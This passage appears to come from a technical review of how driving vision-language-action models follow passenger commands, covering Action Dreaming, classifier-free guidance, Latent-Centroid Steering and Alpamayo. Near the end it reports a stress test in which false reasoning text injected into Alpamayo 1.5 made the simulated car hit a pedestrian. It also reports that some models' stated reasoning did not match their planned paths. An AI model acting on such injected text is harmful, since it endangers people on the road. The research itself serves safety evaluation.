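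None of the five types sends the car into a different exit. According to the supplement to *SimLingo*, the program skips moments inside junctions when it creates lane changes. SimLingo therefore learned to turn from ordinary navigation commands that matched the recorded route. Action Dreaming may have contributed little to its good results on left and right turns in traffic-free tests. NavControl does include turns into a different exit, and training on them made all four of its planners better at following commands.

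Action Dreaming had little effect on ordinary driving. Bench2Drive tests models on 220 short routes. Its driving score is route completion reduced for each infraction, and its success rate is the share of routes completed without any. SimLingo scored 85.07 ± 0.95 and succeeded on 67.27% ± 2.11 of routes with Action Dreaming, compared with 84.41 ± 1.38 and 64.85% ± 2.24 without it. These differences are about as large as the spread between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that the extra instructions did no harm.

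### What SimLingo learned about bad instructions

Half of the Action Dreaming examples carry a marker that tells the model to follow any instruction. In the other half, the model must decide whether the instruction is safe and reject it if not. The program labels each alternative path as safe or unsafe and explains why in a sentence. Most attempts to strengthen commands offer less than this, but Renz and colleagues report success rates only for the mode that always obeys. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the safety marker hardly reduced SimLingo's collisions on dangerous routes.

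A dangerous instruction is also different from an impossible one. Every lane in the generated instructions exists on the map, so the model is not trained on commands involving a missing street. In one drive in the supplement to *SimLingo*, the command was "Turn right" at a junction with no road to the right. The planned path wavered, but the car went straight on and stayed on the road. In another drive, the question "Why is there a tree on the right side?" did not make the car turn right. The model failed when asked for a U-turn, a manoeuvre missing from its training. These are single examples, and they don't show whether SimLingo detected the problem or just followed the lane.

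The main test of Action Dreaming used instructions from a CARLA town that was left out of the instruction training data. But the model's ordinary driving data included routes in that town, so the roads were probably familiar. Language2Drive was a harder test of new instructions. SimLingo completed only two of its 192 opposite pairs, largely because of poor execution.

### Predicting the image that should follow

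*Vega* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) has only one instruction per training scene, but its model learns both to plan eight steps of driving and to generate the camera image the car should see at the end of them. The plan provides 24 numbers to learn from (forward movement, sideways movement and rotation at each step), while the image provides thousands. Vega has separate weights for understanding text and images, generating images and planning, but each part can use the results of earlier ones. After training, it can skip the image and output only the path.

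The group automatically generated instructions for about 97,000 NAVSIM scenes. For each scene, a vision-language model received 14 frames, ten of them from after the current moment, described what the car did and turned the description into an instruction. A program added cues from the car's measured speed, acceleration and turning rate.

The table gives PDM scores on NAVSIM for versions with different training tasks:

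| Training task | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Path only | 51.8 |
| Path and one random future image | 77.3 |
| Path and the next image | 77.9 |

Predicting images clearly helped the planner, but perhaps not by increasing the instruction's influence on the plan. A plan that makes no progress can score 58 if it has no other fault, so the version trained on paths alone had trouble with driving itself. During training, the image generator also receives the correct path. Once the path is known, the instruction adds little about what the camera will see, so the image task does little to train the model to use the instruction.

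The PDM score cannot settle this question, and Zuo and colleagues' only evidence that Vega follows instructions is pictures, mostly of cars that speed up or slow down on request. They also say that a simpler VLA trained on the same instructions often failed to follow them, but they don't report how often either model did so. Testing Vega on NavControl's alternative directions would measure how often it follows instructions.

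Vega's final version scored 87.9, which is hard to compare with the scores of planners that receive only a turn code. The group annotated the test scenes the same way as the training scenes, so a test instruction can reveal what the driver was about to do. For the same reason, the instructions are never impossible to follow, so the model has no examples of a passenger asking for a street that isn't there. All the published tests use NAVSIM scenes, the same kind of data as the training set.

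### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation, can strengthen the command's influence in an existing model without expensive retraining. It runs the model with and without the command and amplifies the difference between the outputs.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. For an action a, an observation o and a command c,

p(a | o, c) ∝ p(a | o) × p(c | a, o).

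The first factor is how likely the action is from the scene alone, and the second is how well the action fits the command. To make the command count for more, raise the second factor to a power w greater than 1. Since p(c | a, o) is proportional to p(a | o, c)/p(a | o), the result is

p_w(a) ∝ p(a | o)^(1−w) × p(a | o, c)^w.

If both distributions are bell curves of the same width, with centres a₀ (without the command) and a_c (with it), the new centre is

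a₀ + w × (a_c − a₀).

With w = 1, the formula gives the model's normal output. At a junction, the distribution without a command has a separate peak for each exit, so applying the formula directly to a path is only an approximation.

In this invented example, w is 3 and the distances show how far to the left the planned path ends after "turn left":

| Situation | Without command | With command | With guidance |
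|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the command | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Model responds weakly | 0 m | 3 m | 9 m |
| Model already turns correctly | 0 m | 10 m | 30 m |
| No street on the left, and the model drifts slightly | 0 m | 1 m | 3 m |

Guidance helps only in the second row. It cannot create a response that the model lacks, and it can make a good response worse. *Cartender* found that removing the command shifted Qwen-Drive's path by 0.06 m on average, and guidance of this strength would increase that shift to 0.18 m. In the last row, guidance turns a harmless drift into a path towards the oncoming lane (in right-hand traffic).

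For a vague command such as "make a turn up ahead", the method amplifies the model's guess. If the model has learned in training to keep its path unchanged when a turn is impossible, guidance has no difference to amplify and does no harm. The car's response to a bad command therefore depends on the original training.

### Latent-Centroid Steering

Running the model twice takes time. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, replaced the second run with a stored correction, which they add to the features from which the model computes its path:

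1. During training, they remove the command from 30% of the examples, so that the model learns to plan with and without one.
2. They then run the training examples through the finished model and average its features z, separately for each command (μ_c) and over all examples (μ_g).
3. They store the difference μ_c − μ_g for every command.
4. While the car drives, the model computes z from the current image and command and plans from z + γ(μ_c − μ_g).

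The factor γ sets the strength, and 0.1 worked best. Applying ordinary guidance to the features gives z + (w − 1)(z − z₀), where z₀ comes from a run without the command. Here, the stored difference replaces z − z₀.

Hu and colleagues built on SimLingo's design and tested their model on Bench2Drive with six commands: left, right, straight, follow the road, change lanes left, and change lanes right. The ranges show the spread over three training runs.

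| Method | Driving score | Routes without infractions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 86.08 ± 1.76 | 65.78% ± 3.90 | 295 ms |
| Guidance on the path | 86.87 ± 1.58 | 70.57% ± 2.43 | 522 ms |
| Guidance on the features | 87.07 ± 0.86 | 70.91% ± 2.20 | 564 ms |
| Latent-Centroid Steering | 87.18 ± 0.52 | 71.16% ± 1.23 | 286 ms |

The saving in time is convincing. At 30 km/h, a car travels 4.7 m while the slowest version makes one decision, but 2.4 m with the stored correction. The gain in driving is less certain, because it amounts to about 12 of 220 routes and SimLingo's own results varied by several points between runs. SimLingo's scores also come from its original paper, and its training differed by including Action Dreaming, questions about the scene and spoken-style commentary. Testing the new model with and without the correction would show the correction's effect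 more clearly.

The paper addresses what it calls the command-following gap but does not measure it. It does not report how far the path moves when the command changes or how often the car takes the requested exit. A higher success rate on Bench2Drive could come from fewer collisions rather than better command following.

One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the benchmark depends little on commands. When the model computed its features without any command and received only the small stored correction, it still completed 62.4% of routes without infractions. Either that correction gives the model enough information to choose the exits, or many routes hardly require a choice.

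On nuScenes, the average path error fell from 0.90 to 0.85 m. But the turn codes there come from the recorded path, so the lower error does not show that the model would follow a different command.

### What the stored correction contains

The features for "turn left" differ from the average partly because of the command and partly because of the places where drivers turn left. Suppose the features were simply a sum of a scene part s and a command part v. Then

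μ_c − μ_g = (average s for command c − average s) + (v_c − average v).

The first bracket describes a typical left-turn scene, perhaps a junction approached at low speed. Adding it on a road without a side street would make the features look slightly more like a junction, which is the wrong change when the command is impossible to follow. Developers could remove it by running every training image with every command before computing the averages. Hu and colleagues used only the command that came with each image.

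The method also needs a fixed list of commands. "Turn left after the second bus stop" has to be shortened to "turn left" before the model can look up the correction for that command, and a vague request has no correction.

Giving the command more weight can produce behavior the passenger would not want. In one illustrated scene, the command was "Follow the road" and a vehicle had stopped temporarily in front. SimLingo planned to go around it, whereas the steered model stayed in its lane and slowed down. That was sensible for a short stop, but the same behavior could leave the car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. None of the tests contains impossible commands, and the group computed the corrections for each dataset from that dataset's own training examples.

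### Guidance in Alpamayo

NVIDIA's documents use "guidance" in two senses. For Alpamayo 1.5, "navigation guidance" just means directions given in words, and NVIDIA's announcement of that version mentions no way to increase their influence on the model.

NVIDIA's published simulator settings for Alpamayo 2 Super include a switch, off by default, for classifier-free guidance on navigation. According to a comment in the settings, the guidance needs two graphics processors with at least 70 GB of memory each. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but NVIDIA recommends distilling the model into a smaller one for use in a car.

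NVIDIA gives no result with guidance switched on and no score for following commands. Its closed-loop AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13, up from 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, reflects failures such as collisions and leaving the road. The low rates of command-following in earlier tests may therefore understate how well the model can follow commands with guidance. The stop-line recordings of Martinez-Sanchez and Greer would suit a comparison, because the original model already responds there, though weakly. It responds much more strongly after fine-tuning on app directions, so the same test could also show whether guidance still helps the fine-tuned model or makes it overshoot.

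### Evidence from robot arms

Robot-arm research has tested directly whether guidance makes models follow commands. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated scene layouts from their fine-tuning but requested feasible tasks that the models had seldom or never practised in those layouts. Some of these tasks involved objects that were absent from the fine-tuning. The best of the three main models, π0.5, completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the practised task in 60.9%.

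Amplifying the difference between the model's actions with and without the instruction raised success to 16.8% and cut how often the robot did the old task to 43.5%. A separate network trained without language better estimated what the robot would do by habit, and using it raised success to 21.7%. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Fang and colleagues note that this kind of guidance cannot supply a skill the model lacks.

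On a real robot, they also varied the number of demonstrations of each alternative task. These are the combined results for four tasks with ten trials each:

| Demonstrations per alternative task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped more than guidance alone, and the combination worked best. If driving is similar, a developer should collect some alternative turns before relying on guidance. The time per decision rose only moderately, from 80 to about 130 ms, because the two runs were done in parallel.

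One result conflicts with the training method for Latent-Centroid Steering. When Fang and colleagues trained the robot model with some instructions removed, its success on one group of tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance, because the model learned to act without language. Hu and colleagues found that removing 30% of commands worked best, but they judged this by driving scores. Their stored correction uses only features computed with a command, so it may not need this training step. The robot tests also contain no impossible instructions.

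### A separate choice of manoeuvre

Another way to give the command more weight is to split the task between an upper model, which turns the passenger's request into a simple manoeuvre, and a lower policy, which carries it out. Roh and colleagues used this split in 2019 with five sub-tasks. Senna, a more recent driving system that Hu and colleagues cite, also separates the high-level intention from control of the car.

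The best evidence for splitting comes from Qwen-Drive. Five metres before the stop line, it followed 89% of alternative commands when given a code and 34% when given only a sentence. With an upper model that chose the right code 38% of the time, Qwen-Drive would therefore follow about as many commands as it did with sentences alone (0.38 × 0.89 ≈ 0.34). If the upper model were right 95% of the time, Qwen-Drive would follow about 85%. This assumes that a wrong code never produces the right turn and that the request fits one of the codes.

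The upper model is also a natural place to handle bad commands, because it can compare the request with a map, keep the car in its lane until the turn appears, or ask the passenger which of two streets they mean. Guidance and stored corrections have no equivalent step. But the split alone does not make the upper model detect bad commands. If it sends "left" on a road without a left turn, a lower policy that follows commands very closely may drive off the road. Wang and colleagues trained CANDID to replace such commands with "stay in lane" before it plans the steering, and a modern two-level system could use the same safeguard.

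Alpamayo 2 Super can already state its plan as short labels, such as "yield" or "change lanes", which NVIDIA calls meta-actions. NVIDIA suggests passing them to a separate planner, or using them to check whether the path matches the intention. On 94,000 internal clips, the overlap between predicted and correct labels was 74.59 out of 100 for sideways movement, 61.91 for speed and 73.55 for lane choice. These figures measure how well the labels match recorded drives, not whether the labels would change with a passenger's command or whether the model's own path agrees with them.

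### When the stated direction and the path disagree

Many VLAs contain an informal version of this split. They generate a decision as text, then compute a path that can draw on that text. If the path does not follow the decision, better reasoning about the command will not get the car to the correct exit.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (October 2026) checked this for Alpamayo and AutoVLA in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence of tokens. They selected scenes in which the model's reasoning stated a move to the left or right, then recorded which side the planned path ended on. The last column gives the distance between the median endpoints of paths described as "left" and "right".

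| Model and data | Scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's recordings | 121 | 59 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's recordings | 155 | 71 (46%) | 0.01 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's recordings | 74 | 66 (89%) | – |
| AutoVLA, nuScenes scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) | 7.06 m |

For Alpamayo-R1, the first version, and for its successor, the stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than a coin toss. The extra round of reinforcement learning that developers gave Alpamayo 1.5 does not seem to have solved this. Unfamiliar images probably don't explain the result, because the recordings are NVIDIA's own and in the format the Alpamayo models expect.

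However, this does not mean that Alpamayo takes the wrong exit half the time, because the quoted examples are small movements, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". On a road that bends right with a radius of 300 m, the car ends up about 4 m to the right after 50 m, so a real nudge of half a metre to the left would count as a contradiction. Measuring sideways movement from the centre of the lane would correct for the bend, and counting junctions separately would show how often the model writes "left" and turns right.

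AutoVLA's high agreement between text and path may not mean that one causes the other, because the driving instruction it receives can influence both. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the text while keeping the images fixed. On NVIDIA's recordings, changing the meaning of AutoVLA's written decision moved its path by an average of 0.26 m beyond the effect of a paraphrase. Deleting the text moved it by 0.67 m. Alpamayo 1.5's path moved by 0.64 m when the decision's meaning changed, but hardly at all when the text was deleted. Alpamayo 1.5 therefore depended more on the meaning of its text, even though its text matched its path less often. Still, changing the decision had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

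### Text that can override the cameras

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found a similar contrast for speed by replacing the reasoning of three models in CARLA. When the text falsely reported a car blocking an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed down and covered 20.1 m less in 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo-R1's reaction was three to five times weaker in single predictions. ORION, another driving VLA, usually acted in line with its reasoning, but its path responded to the text without depending on what the text meant. Shuffling the words of a braking text left the effect unchanged, and repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect.

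If a model's path follows its reasoning text more closely, mistakes in the text will also affect the path. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and made Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning state that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when the model used its own reasoning. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, it never crashed. CARLA's simulated images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo and probably weakened its vision, so the effect may be smaller on real roads.

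The same danger applies to a split system. The lower policy should follow the upper model's choice of exit but not its mistakes about what is on the road. A developer could test this by sending every manoeuvre code straight to the lower policy, first at junctions where the exit is open, then where a pedestrian or a barrier blocks it, and then where it does not exist. Because the test bypasses the upper model, any path into the barrier would be an error in the lower policy.
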